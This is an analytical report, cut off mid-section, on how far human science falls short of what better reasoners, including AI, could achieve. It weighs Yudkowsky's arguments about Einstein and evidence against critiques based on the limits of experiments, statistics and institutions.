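# How far human science falls short of what better reasoners could achieve

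## What it means for science to fall short

Scientists pick a question, gather observations, draw conclusions, and use those conclusions to decide what to study next. Any of these steps can go wrong. Psychologists and medical researchers have published results that later teams could not reproduce, researchers across whole fields have overlooked correct ideas for decades, and hospitals have run trials too small to give a clear answer. People who study science disagree about how much of this comes from poor thinking, and therefore about how much of it better thinking would fix.

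In this report, a *better reasoner* is a person, group or machine that draws more accurate conclusions and makes better choices than today's scientists when given the same evidence. *Headroom* is the gap between what science achieves now and what a better reasoner could achieve with the same data, instruments and money.

### A fair comparison

To find how far science falls short, we have to compare how far different reasoners get with the same data, instruments and money. A modern astronomer knows far more than Galileo did, but most of that advantage comes from better telescopes and four centuries of records, so it is not evidence that Galileo reasoned badly.

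A better reasoner would choose better experiments, so it would soon have different data at the same cost. Inference and the choice of experiments therefore need to be measured separately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) does this by having language models identify proteins in invented worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six available experiments. Because the researchers wrote the rules of each world, they could calculate what a reasoner ought to believe after any set of results. Their "passive oracle" draws the correct inferences from the experiments the model chose and the results it got. Their "active oracle" also chooses its own experiments. A model whose beliefs differ from the passive oracle's has misread its evidence. The active oracle's lead over the model combines errors in inference and in choosing experiments, since a model with mistaken beliefs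 also tends to choose poor experiments. Without reasoning first, every model ended up giving the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than the active oracle did. With reasoning, the best of them matched the active oracle in the simpler worlds.

Real science has no such answer key. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead compared human experts and AI models on the same eight machine-learning problems, with 40 hours on one graphics processor per attempt. Both sides described their experiments to the same coding program, which wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. Differences in the outcome should therefore come from how well each side designed and interpreted the experiments. The comparison still doesn't meet the "same money" condition, because an expert's attempt cost about $9,100 on average, including salary, against $282 for the best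 model.

The size of the shortfall also depends on which scientists are compared with the better reasoner. It may be large for the typical scientist even if it is small for the best. Training or imitation could close much of the distance between a typical researcher and a very good one, but nobody alive can demonstrate how to go beyond the best. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) illustrates the difference on a small scale. It re-analyses experiments in which people saw some evidence and guessed which of two cages it had come from, and it scores each person's chance of guessing right as a share of a perfect reasoner's chance. People came close to the ideal on average, with considerable variation, and the most efficient type nearly matched it. The result is a poor guide to how near anyone comes to the ideal in research, because the participants were people in general rather than scientists and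 the puzzle had only two hypotheses, with known probabilities.

Jaffe and Sherburn set their bar at the best expert attempt on each problem. With 24 experts spread over eight problems, that means the best of about three people, which is better than a typical expert and probably short of the best in the world. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI development may speed up, uses the spread in ability among people as its unit. Its "superhuman AI researcher" matches the top human researcher. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" is above the top researcher at an AI project by twice the distance between that person and the median one. This definition does not guarantee that an ability so far above the top researcher's is possible.

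### Four symptoms and three causes

Science can fall short when scientists believe false results. The most familiar sign of this is a failed replication, in which a repeat study with new data does not reproduce the original result. Scientists may also ignore true ideas. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide in the air increased, and the blog Planned Obsolescence cites him as one of many individuals who saw further than the scientific community of their time.

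Scientists sometimes fail to draw a conclusion from evidence already in print. In the 1980s, one group of papers dealt with fish oil and blood viscosity, and another with blood viscosity in Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes. No publication connected fish oil with the syndrome until Don Swanson, an information scientist, did so in 1986. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) attributes the gap to the size of the literature, which is too large for any human to read and integrate. Swanson's idea was a hypothesis worth testing rather than a proven treatment, but anyone with access to the papers could have proposed it earlier.

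Finally, researchers may run experiments that tell them little. The best-documented cases are clinical trials. Hutchinson, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice*, define a trial's informativeness as its ability to guide clinical, policy or research decisions. Many trials fall short by standards of this sort, though how many depends on the standard. *International Stakeholder Guidance for Improving Informativeness of Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) mentions accounts in which more than half of all trials are poor. *A maturity model for the scientific review of clinical trial designs* (2024) cites a study in which only 6 per cent of trials with non-industry funding met all four of the conditions applied.

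These symptoms have three causes. The *reasoning shortfall* comes from poor inference or a poor choice of what to study. No reasoning can remove the *evidence limit*, because the necessary observations do not yet exist. The *institutional shortfall* comes from incentives, funding, publishing and hierarchy, and it can persist even where individuals reason well.

Limits of evidence, institutions and reasoning all affected the drug trials of early 2020. Evidence was limited because nobody had yet observed how existing drugs affected patients with COVID-19, and no amount of thought could have produced those observations. But *Improving Trial Informativeness* (2025) cites a finding that 42 per cent of the COVID-19 trials in western Europe had poor designs and contributed to research waste. It adds that review processes generally fail to catch flaws early enough to correct them, which is an institutional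 failure. On reasoning, *A maturity model* reports a consensus that investigators in trials of all kinds are too optimistic about how many patients they can recruit and how large an effect they will find.

Such optimism can lead researchers to run trials too small to detect a real benefit. In an invented example, 20 per cent of patients die under usual care and a drug actually lowers this to 16 per cent. A trial needs roughly 1,450 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit at the usual threshold of statistical significance. A team that expects the drug to halve deaths will calculate that 200 per group is enough, but a trial of that size has only about an 18 per cent chance of detecting the real benefit.

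The percentages of waste due to each cause need not add up to a hundred, because the same waste can have more than one cause. Better judgement in the team would have prevented the undersized trial, and so would a competent early review. Not every institutional shortfall is a mistake. Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which excludes rumours and impressions that a perfectly rational juror would count as evidence. Such strict rules slow down good reasoners but also restrain bad ones, and an institution usually cannot tell in advance which it is dealing with.

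### What ideal inference looks like

The standard account of ideal inference is Bayes' rule, after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on it appeared in 1763. The rule gives the amount by which a belief should move when evidence arrives. In terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a biologist thinks a proposed link between a gene and a disease has a 10 per cent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. Her study produces a result that is 20 times more likely if the link is real than if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 9, which is a probability of 20 in 29, or about 69 per cent.

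Suppose that ten of every 100 links biologists propose are true, and that a certain result turns up for 80 per cent of the true links and 4 per cent of the false ones. Among 100 proposed links, the result will turn up for an average of eight true ones and 3.6 false ones, so a link with this result has about a 69 per cent chance of being true. A biologist who forgot how rare true links are would take the odds to be 20 to 1 and report 95 per cent confidence. One who ignored the result would stay at 10 per cent, though both had the evidence to reach 69.

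A second result of the same strength would raise the odds to 400 to 9, a probability of 98 per cent, provided it is independent of the first. If both studies share a faulty instrument, the multiplication is wrong and 98 per cent confidence is not justified.

Better reasoning stops helping when an observation is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and under the rule the odds stay where they were, however good the reasoner. This is the clearest case of the evidence limit. The rule also does not supply the starting odds. Someone who began at odds of 1 to 99 would reach a probability of only 17 per cent after the biologist's first result, so two careful people can disagree for some time before there is enough evidence to bring them to agreement.

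In practice scientists also have to think of the hypotheses and work out what each predicts. An explanation that nobody has thought of gets no probability, even if all the calculations are correct. King notes that humans typically consider only one or a few hypotheses at a time, while a machine can keep probabilities for a large set.

### Choosing the experiment

Bayes' rule starts from results that somebody has already decided to collect. For the decision itself, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 to value an experiment by its expected information, the average amount by which its result will reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. In a noise-free test the true hypothesis completely determines the outcome. If such a test has two possible outcomes, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, then:

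expected information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A test with a 50/50 outcome yields 1 bit of information. A test whose outcome the researcher can predict with 95 per cent confidence yields about 0.29 bits on average. A surprising result yields about 4.3 bits, but it comes only one time in twenty.

This difference adds up over a series of tests. With 32 equally likely explanations for some effect, a researcher who can always find a test that splits the remaining candidates in half needs five tests, while one whose tests yield 0.29 bits each needs between 17 and 18 on average. If every test costs the same, the first researcher spends less than a third as much to get the answer, with the same instruments and no better inference. King describes a real case of this kind, a screen of drug combinations covering 206 drugs and 16 cell lines. An algorithm selected which combinations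 to test, and its predictions became useful after about 4 per cent of the possible experiments.

A test can have an unpredictable outcome and still be uninformative. A coin toss, for example, reveals nothing about proteins. The information from a noisy test is the uncertainty in its outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the truth. This subtraction leaves very little for the undersized drug trial. If the drug is equally likely to have the four-point benefit or none, and we look only at whether the result reaches significance, the trial with 200 patients per group yields about 0.03 bits. The trial with 1,450 per group yields about 0.48, roughly fifteen times the information for seven times the patients.

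No real reasoner can fully follow this ideal. King points out that finding the cheapest sequence of experiments is computationally intractable in general, so machines too must rely on approximations. He also argues for choosing the experiment with the greatest expected scientific value, allowing for its cost, duration, risk of failure and importance, rather than maximising information alone, but the formula doesn't specify how to decide which questions are important.

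### Research taste

Researchers use *research taste* to mean skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn define it this way, though their contest fixes the problems in advance and so doesn't test the choice of problem. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses the word "taste" more narrowly, for the ability to judge which untested ideas deserve pursuit. Someone may have that ability without being able to come up with good ideas.

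*You can't skip exploration*, an essay on experimentation and AI, treats taste as a feel for the value of information, learned mostly through experience in a particular field. It divides research output into throughput (how many experiments one runs), modelling efficiency (how much general insight one gets from each) and exploration quality (how well one chooses them). This division fits the definition of headroom fairly well, because extra throughput usually takes more equipment or staff, which a fair comparison rules out, while a better reasoner could improve the other two with the same resources.

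How much this would add to the output of science is less clear. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) models scientific productivity as the product of four terms: question generation, idea generation, design generation and testing. In this model, doubling the quality of the questions doubles output. But if testing slows to a tenth of its former rate, output also falls to a tenth, unless the other stages improve enough to compensate.

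AI forecasters care about taste because AI companies have limited computing power for experiments. Once machines write all the code, faster coding adds little because experiments still have to wait for hardware. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes taste as a multiplier on computing. Jaffe and Sherburn measure it as a compute multiplier, meaning how many times less experimental computing a researcher needs than a reference researcher to reach the same result.

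In the AI Futures Model, the fastest scenarios usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capabilities take less time than the last. This depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measured rate of improvement into the model, the probability of such a singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and that skill in choosing problems, which they did not measure, improves just as fast. It also assumes that taste can rise far above that of the best human researchers, because a limit only slightly above them would end the trend early.

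Opinions on the size of the gap fall into three camps. Some people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Einstein's Speed* (2008), think it is very large. Others stress that even an excellent reasoner depends on evidence and has to wait for experiments to supply it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* and *You can't skip exploration* both take this view. A third camp sees the institutions of science as the main obstacle and thinks they would hold back a better reasoner much as they hold back good scientists now.

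## The case that the headroom is very large

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, has argued in essays since 2007 that the headroom is very large. He claims that by the time scientists accept a correct theory, they usually have far more evidence than it takes to find it. If so, a reasoner who wasted less evidence could have reached the same theories from fewer observations.

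### How much evidence it takes to find a theory

In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky counts evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds on the correct hypothesis. Suppose an effect has a million possible explanations, all equally likely at first, and only one is right. One bit of evidence can rule out half of the wrong ones, and ten bits leave about a thousand. Twenty bits leave, on average, about one wrong explanation beside the right one, which then has a probability of about 51 per cent. Seven more bits raise this to 99 per cent. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to find the right explanation rather than to become sure of it.

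Yudkowsky's example has 100 million candidate theories, so it takes about 27 bits of evidence to bring the correct one to even odds. A test that lets through only one wrong theory in a million would still leave about a hundred wrong theories.

His argument, put together from several essays, runs roughly like this:

1. Picking the right theory out of a vast number takes a corresponding amount of evidence, whether the scientist calculates or follows a hunch.
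2. Some scientists have picked out the right theory before anybody made the observations that convinced their colleagues. They must already have had enough evidence to find it.
3. It would be a coincidence if they had exactly enough, and human brains waste evidence. They probably had much more than an ideal reasoner would need.
4. Most scientists need even more evidence than these few did.

The conclusion is that an ideal reasoner could find correct theories with a small part of the evidence that science now uses.

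The first premise is true only on average. Someone who picks at random from a million theories has a one-in-a-million chance of being right without any evidence, so the second premise works only if the successful scientists were not simply lucky. The bits are also illustrative, not measured. Yudkowsky made up a figure of 29.3 bits for general relativity, and nobody knows how many rival theories of gravity there were or how probable each one was at the start.

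### The example of general relativity

Yudkowsky's main example is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In this theory, mass curves space and time, and planets follow the straightest available paths through them. Astronomers had one well-measured conflict with Newton's theory of gravity. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was shifting by 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 degrees) per century more than it predicted.

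Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein got his evidence mostly from the other laws of physics. Special relativity, his 1905 theory, had already dropped absolute speed, because nobody inside a closed room can tell the speed of a steadily moving room. Einstein then wanted a theory in which nobody in the room could tell acceleration from gravity either. This would explain why the mass that resists a push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which is a coincidence in Newton's theory. The new theory also had to agree with special relativity and conserve energy and momentum.

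A few general requirements can rule out nearly every candidate theory. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that if gravity is the curvature of a four-dimensional spacetime, energy and momentum are conserved, and the equations are limited in how complicated they may be, then they must be Einstein's equations, with only two constants left to measure. The difficult step was to think of gravity as curvature.

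To support his fourth premise, Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists kept Newton's theory and added corrections to it. They explain Mercury's orbit by distortions of the ether, the medium once thought to carry light, and add more corrections when they find that clocks in aeroplanes run slightly fast. Eventually somebody unites all the corrections in Einstein's equations, and everyone agrees that no reasoner could have found them from Mercury's orbit alone. The story makes the fair point that we can't infer how much data a theory required from how much people had when they found it. But he invented this Earth, so the story isn't evidence of how much data real scientists waste.

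### What Mercury contributed

We can roughly estimate how much evidence the Mercury figure provided. Suppose a wrong theory was equally likely to predict any extra shift between 0 and 100 arcseconds. It would have a 1 per cent chance of landing within half an arcsecond of 43, so a match provides about 7 bits of evidence. That is enough to raise a theory's probability from 50 to 99 per cent, but far too little to find one theory among a million. Yudkowsky therefore seems to be right that Einstein must have narrowed the field by other means.

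His history is less accurate. He writes that Einstein used Mercury only to check the finished theory, and that Einstein made no mistake in his years of armchair reasoning that he needed further experimental evidence to correct. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes a calculation that Einstein made in 1913 with his friend Michele Besso to test an earlier draft of the theory. The draft accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds, but Einstein kept it until late 1915, as the historian Galina Weinstein recounts in *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012).

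Pure reasoning also misled Einstein during those years. In *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), Weinstein notes that Einstein proposed several versions of an argument against general covariance, the requirement that the laws take the same form in every system of coordinates. The final theory meets that requirement. In November 1915, he repeated the 1913 calculation almost unchanged with the new equations and got all 43 arcseconds.

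These corrections weaken Yudkowsky's story more than his conclusion. Astronomers already had the figure of 43 in 1913, and Einstein's argument against covariance already contained its flaw. A better reasoner might have saved most of two years without any new observations. This is uncertain because a result of 18 did not clearly refute the draft. Astronomers had suggested that unseen matter near the Sun was affecting Mercury, and this could have accounted for the rest.

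### Was Einstein lucky?

Yudkowsky warns of a selection effect, since people remember the scientist who reached the truth first from the least evidence and forget others who tried the same thing and failed. An early commenter on his essay asked what percentage of scientists using Einstein's method had been right, but nobody seems to have counted.

Some attempts failed. In 1867 the British physicist William Thomson proposed that atoms were vortices in the ether, and mathematicians worked on this elegant theory for about twenty years before most researchers gave it up. As late as 1903, the American physicist Albert Michelson wrote that it "ought to be true even if it is not". Einstein spent much of his last thirty years using similar methods to look for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and never found one.

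Yudkowsky replies that there are too many possible theories for chance to explain the successes, and that Einstein succeeded several times in a row. This reply is sound but incomplete. Suppose that one in a hundred physicists who reason this way finds the right theory among a million possibilities. Random guessing would succeed once in a million times, so their reasoning must have narrowed the possibilities by a factor of 10,000. That provides about 13 of the 20 bits needed to identify the right theory, and the other 7 come from luck.

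But each of the hundred then has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, however confident he feels. A match with Mercury would raise his chance to about even, and he would still need further evidence, such as that from the eclipse expeditions of 1919, which tested Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. With these invented numbers, a weaker form of the second premise holds, but the third does not. Good reasoning contributed much to finding the theory, but the person who found it did not have enough evidence to be sure.

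A separate objection is that Einstein relied on a century of other people's experiments. Maxwell's equations, which led to special relativity, built on the work of Michael Faraday and others on electricity and magnetism, and careful measurements had shown that inertial and gravitational mass were equal. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says Einstein "just used the data he already had, more effectively". The objection does little to weaken a claim about headroom, because a fair comparison gives the better reasoner the same experiments.

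### The falling apple

Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim in *That Alien Message* (2008). He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and the stars begin to flicker, once a second, in a pattern that encodes a picture. Each picture contains about 4.2 million bits, and a new one arrives every ten years. The world's scientists work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and then work out most of the laws by which the objects move.

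He thinks a superintelligence would surpass us at reasoning by roughly as much as that civilisation surpasses a person glancing at the pictures. He says that if it watched an apple fall through a webcam, it would think of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He grants that inference has a limit, since one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he objects that people hear "limited" and assume the limit is close to human performance, and he points out that the power of a supernova is also limited.

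A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim in detail in 2023. Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration, because two give a speed and the third shows whether it has changed. An observer could learn from them that the apple speeds up as it falls, but this doesn't show that masses attract each other. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction, the observer has to suppose that an object off-screen is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple.

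A second apple would not help, because the gravitational pull between two 100-gram apples hanging half a metre apart is about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. The camera also could not reveal how gravity changes with distance, since gravity strengthens by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre. Frames after the first few add almost no new information.

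A constant force, Newton's theory and general relativity all make the three frames practically equally probable, so by Bayes' rule only their prior odds can separate them. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, because he says only that the superintelligence would have general relativity under consideration. A mind that had explored enough mathematics might well consider it, but would have no reason to act on it. Einstein started from an idea close to the accelerating spaceship, but he also had Maxwell's equations and special relativity to guide him, and a webcam shows neither.

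titotal expects that an AI could deduce the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same information, only not without the experiments. The apple therefore tells us rather little about headroom in science, where the better reasoner starts with everything scientists have already measured.

### Thinking in place of experiments

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page in its online supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, concedes that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. It compares this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, making it only two and a half times faster overall.

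The supplement answers that thinking can replace some experiments. A good reasoner may notice that earlier observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It may run many crude tests in parallel, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It could build better equipment, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug the reasoner wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. Sometimes it can skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its guesses is true.

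Only the first and last of these eliminate an experiment. The others replace a slow experiment with a faster one, and building new equipment may itself require experiments. The supplement's example of people overcoming such delays is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget. But most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment, so better instruments were part of the reason.

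The supplement also uses general relativity to argue that scientists wait for tests they don't need. It says that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, although Mercury's orbit had already confirmed it. But Einstein finished the theory in 1915, less than four years before that test. Eight years fits only if we count from 1911, when he published an early prediction of how far the Sun would bend starlight. That prediction was about half the correct size, so an accurate eclipse measurement before 1915 would have counted against him.

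Yudkowsky and Soares make a sounder point about old evidence. Many scientists give a theory less credit for explaining facts already known, since a theorist can adjust it to fit them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this rule a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating. Under Bayes' rule, it doesn't matter when an observation was made, provided that the theorist did not tailor the theory to it. Einstein's equations had no constant he could adjust to fit Mercury's orbit. He had tried one earlier theory on the orbit, but if each wrong theory had a 1 per cent chance of matching it, the chance of a match from two wrong theories was only about 2 per cent.

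### Can a machine repeat Einstein's step?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity. Several groups have since built models of this kind. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes one that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on text from before 1900. He told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It mostly failed, but it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.

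Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on text from before 1931 and describes such models as free of contamination by construction. Yet 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because historical documents often carry wrong dates. The model is also small by current standards, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). If such a model failed to discover relativity, we would learn little about what a strong reasoner could do with the same texts.

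Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees with Yudkowsky that Einstein had too little data to find the theory by generalising from observations. He argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of making the leap to them. He thinks this is a bigger problem than size. An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gives him some support. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law, and it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each.

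"Structurally incapable" still looks too strong. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions. Zahavy's argument is also about only one kind of machine, and he proposes another that would build physical models of the world. If he is right, the headroom may be just as large but take longer to reach.

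### Evolution and the range of human ability

Another argument for large headroom comes from evolution. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that people do science with a general reasoning ability that evolved for survival, not for science. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". His reasoning is that the first species clever enough to build a civilisation would do so long before evolution could make it much cleverer.

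AI researchers, by contrast, could be trained directly for research. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine them spending the equivalent of a million years on a five-year-old field of mathematics, or mastering many sciences at once and applying ideas from one to another.

This is a good reason to doubt that human brains are near the ceiling, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Scientists also have mathematics, statistics, computers and the criticism of colleagues, all of which people developed partly to make up for their weaknesses. A better reasoner has to improve on what scientists can do with all of these.

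Differences among people may suggest how much ability matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that researchers vary only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Their evidence is mainly citation counts, which probably exaggerate the gap because famous papers attract more citations. They also mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "world" team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. The team's size did not make up for Kasparov's greater ability, but the comparison with science is limited because chess players don't have to wait for experiments.

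Kaj Sotala examines the research on human skill in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). On the account he follows, experts build mental representations that help them notice what matters and predict what will happen next. To do this, they need practice with clear feedback in a subject that has stable patterns. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both and become very good. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and behavioural researchers do much worse, which is a problem for the sciences that depend on behavioural researchers.

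Sotala then asks whether an AI could do better at the two parts of expertise, recognising patterns and simulating what will happen. People can usually keep only about three causes and six steps in a mental simulation, probably because of limited working memory, and a machine could handle many more. Small improvements may also help a lot. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead. They worked on many questions for a few hours a day, so Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others.

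He finds no sign that the benefits of ability stop at the top of the human range. A long-running American study followed people who had scored in the top 1 per cent on tests when young. In the lowest quarter of this group, 3.8 per cent later earned patents, compared with 7.5 per cent in the highest quarter and 19 per cent in a group selected at one in 10,000. Patents are only a rough sign of good research, and the ablest children may also have had better teachers and more encouragement. Still, we would not expect such differences if ability stopped mattering somewhere in the top 1 per cent.

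Sotala adds that human intelligence is limited partly by factors unrelated to how useful intelligence is, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses. It would be a strange coincidence if better thinking stopped being useful at exactly the level these factors allow. He expects that an AI could master mathematics and software security largely from existing material, but thinks physics would probably need new experiments.

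## The case that experiments or institutions set the limit

Few of Yudkowsky's critics deny that a better reasoner would get more out of the same data, but they think a shortage of evidence or the institutions of science would soon stop it.

### How far data can go

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a computer scientist who has worked on AI at Amazon and Google Brain, argues that any set of data has a "maximum inference", the most that anybody could conclude from it. For example, suppose someone with three siblings tells you that the first is male and the second female. No intelligence, however great, can work out the third's sex from this.

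The essay adds that real reasoners fall far short of this maximum, because working out what data imply takes computation. For example, a map contains all the information needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but checking every route would take longer than the universe has existed. This example only weakly supports the claim, because solvers don't have to check each route individually. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and proved it was the shortest, with methods that rule out vast numbers of routes at once. Clever methods may solve problems that brute force can't, and people who think better reasoners could achieve much more expect roughly this to happen in science.

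The essay's main argument is that knowledge has to build on earlier knowledge, as a child learns to multiply before learning about powers. Evolution or a designer can supply some knowledge in advance, but that knowledge also had to come from somewhere. The essay concludes that training an AI will always take a lot of data and time. One reader objected that the program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in an afternoon from the rules alone. But it did so by playing tens of millions of games against itself. This was possible because the rules of chess amount to a perfect simulator, and chemists have nothing comparable for most reactions.

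All this bears more on how long it takes to train an AI than on how far science could improve, since a better reasoner in science starts with everything scientists already know. The limit may also be far above human performance, as Yudkowsky argues. The essay's author was unsure, and would not have been surprised to learn either that people are close to the limit on learning from data or that they aren't.

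A related argument concerns exploration, which in AI research means acting in order to find something out. Even someone who reasoned better than anyone else and knew everything that anyone knows would have to experiment to learn what nobody has discovered. Reasoning would help them choose experiments, but they would also need research taste, which comes mostly from doing research in the field. Nobody is born with an instinct for how to test a new material. Experts who change fields usually need time to learn the new one, and experts' intuitions go out of date as their field advances.

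This argument does not apply to anyone with a perfect simulation, who can experiment inside it. It is also compatible with large gains, because it explains where research taste comes from without limiting how good it can get. Many copies of an AI could pool their experience and soon have more than any human gets in a career.

### Telling two coins apart

Statistics offers firmer support. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to know which, with a 1 per cent chance of error either way. The mathematician Abraham Wald proposed a test for such problems in the 1940s. The observer starts at even odds. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5), and each tail multiplies them by 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5). She stops when the odds reach 99 to 1 in either direction.

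The average number of flips is the evidence she needs divided by the evidence she gets per flip. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Sequential probability ratio test*, gives the general formula. For a coin that is in fact fair, with the same error rate *ε* on both sides, it becomes:

average flips ≈ (1 − 2*ε*) ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*) ÷ *D*

*D* = −½ ln 1.2 − ½ ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0204

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *D* is the average evidence for fairness from one flip of a fair coin. When *ε* is 0.01, the numerator is about 4.50, so she needs about 221 flips if the coin is fair and about 224 if it is biased. Both figures are slightly too low, because the last flip usually moves the odds a little past 99 to 1.

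An observer who fixed the number of flips in advance would need about 530, so Wald's method saves more than half. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer flips on average, so a superintelligence that could only flip the coin would also need about 221 on average.

Small effects take far more flips to detect. If the biased coin landed heads 51 per cent of the time instead of 60, the average would rise from 221 flips to about 22,500. Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent adds far fewer flips, raising the average for the 60 per cent coin to only about 340.

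One reply is that a better reasoner would stop flipping and run a different experiment. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) recounts how the statistician Herman Chernoff extended Wald's problem in 1959 to an observer who can choose a different experiment at each step. Suppose a scanner can tell the two coins apart by their shape, with 95 per cent accuracy and independent errors. Each reading multiplies the odds in favour of the coin it indicates by 19, so two that agree multiply them by 361. If the observer scans until one answer is two readings ahead, she needs about 2.2 scans on average and is wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If a scan takes as much effort as a flip, choosing the better experiment reduces her effort by a factor of 100, while analysing the flips in the best way reduced it by a factor of about 2.4.

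Chernoff also found a lower limit, which *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates in a more general setting. For any given set of experiments, every strategy for choosing among them requires at least a certain average amount of experimentation once the permitted error is very small. To go below that limit, the observer has to add a new experiment to the set, perhaps by inventing the scanner, and that may itself take many experiments. The coin example therefore leaves the argument with Yudkowsky open, and the answer depends on how often scientists run less informative experiments when they already have the means to run much better ones.

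### Theories that take decades to confirm

The coin example has only two hypotheses, and the observer knows exactly what each predicts. Major theories are harder to judge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explored this difficulty in *Michael Nielsen*, an April 2026 interview with a pioneer of quantum computing, and developed the idea in an essay, *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*. RLVR is a way of training AI on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as coding. Some people expect AI to excel at science too, because experiments can check theories. Patel answers that checking a major theory may take centuries, and that the results may favour the wrong theory in the meantime.

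Patel's main example is Copernicus, who in 1543 put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. According to Patel, this system predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system and needed even more epicycles, the small circles that astronomers added to make the orbits fit. If the Earth moved, the nearer stars should have appeared to shift slightly over the year, but nobody measured such a shift until 1838. Copernicus's system did naturally explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and it implied the phases of Venus that Galileo saw in 1610. But so did a rival system in which the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth.

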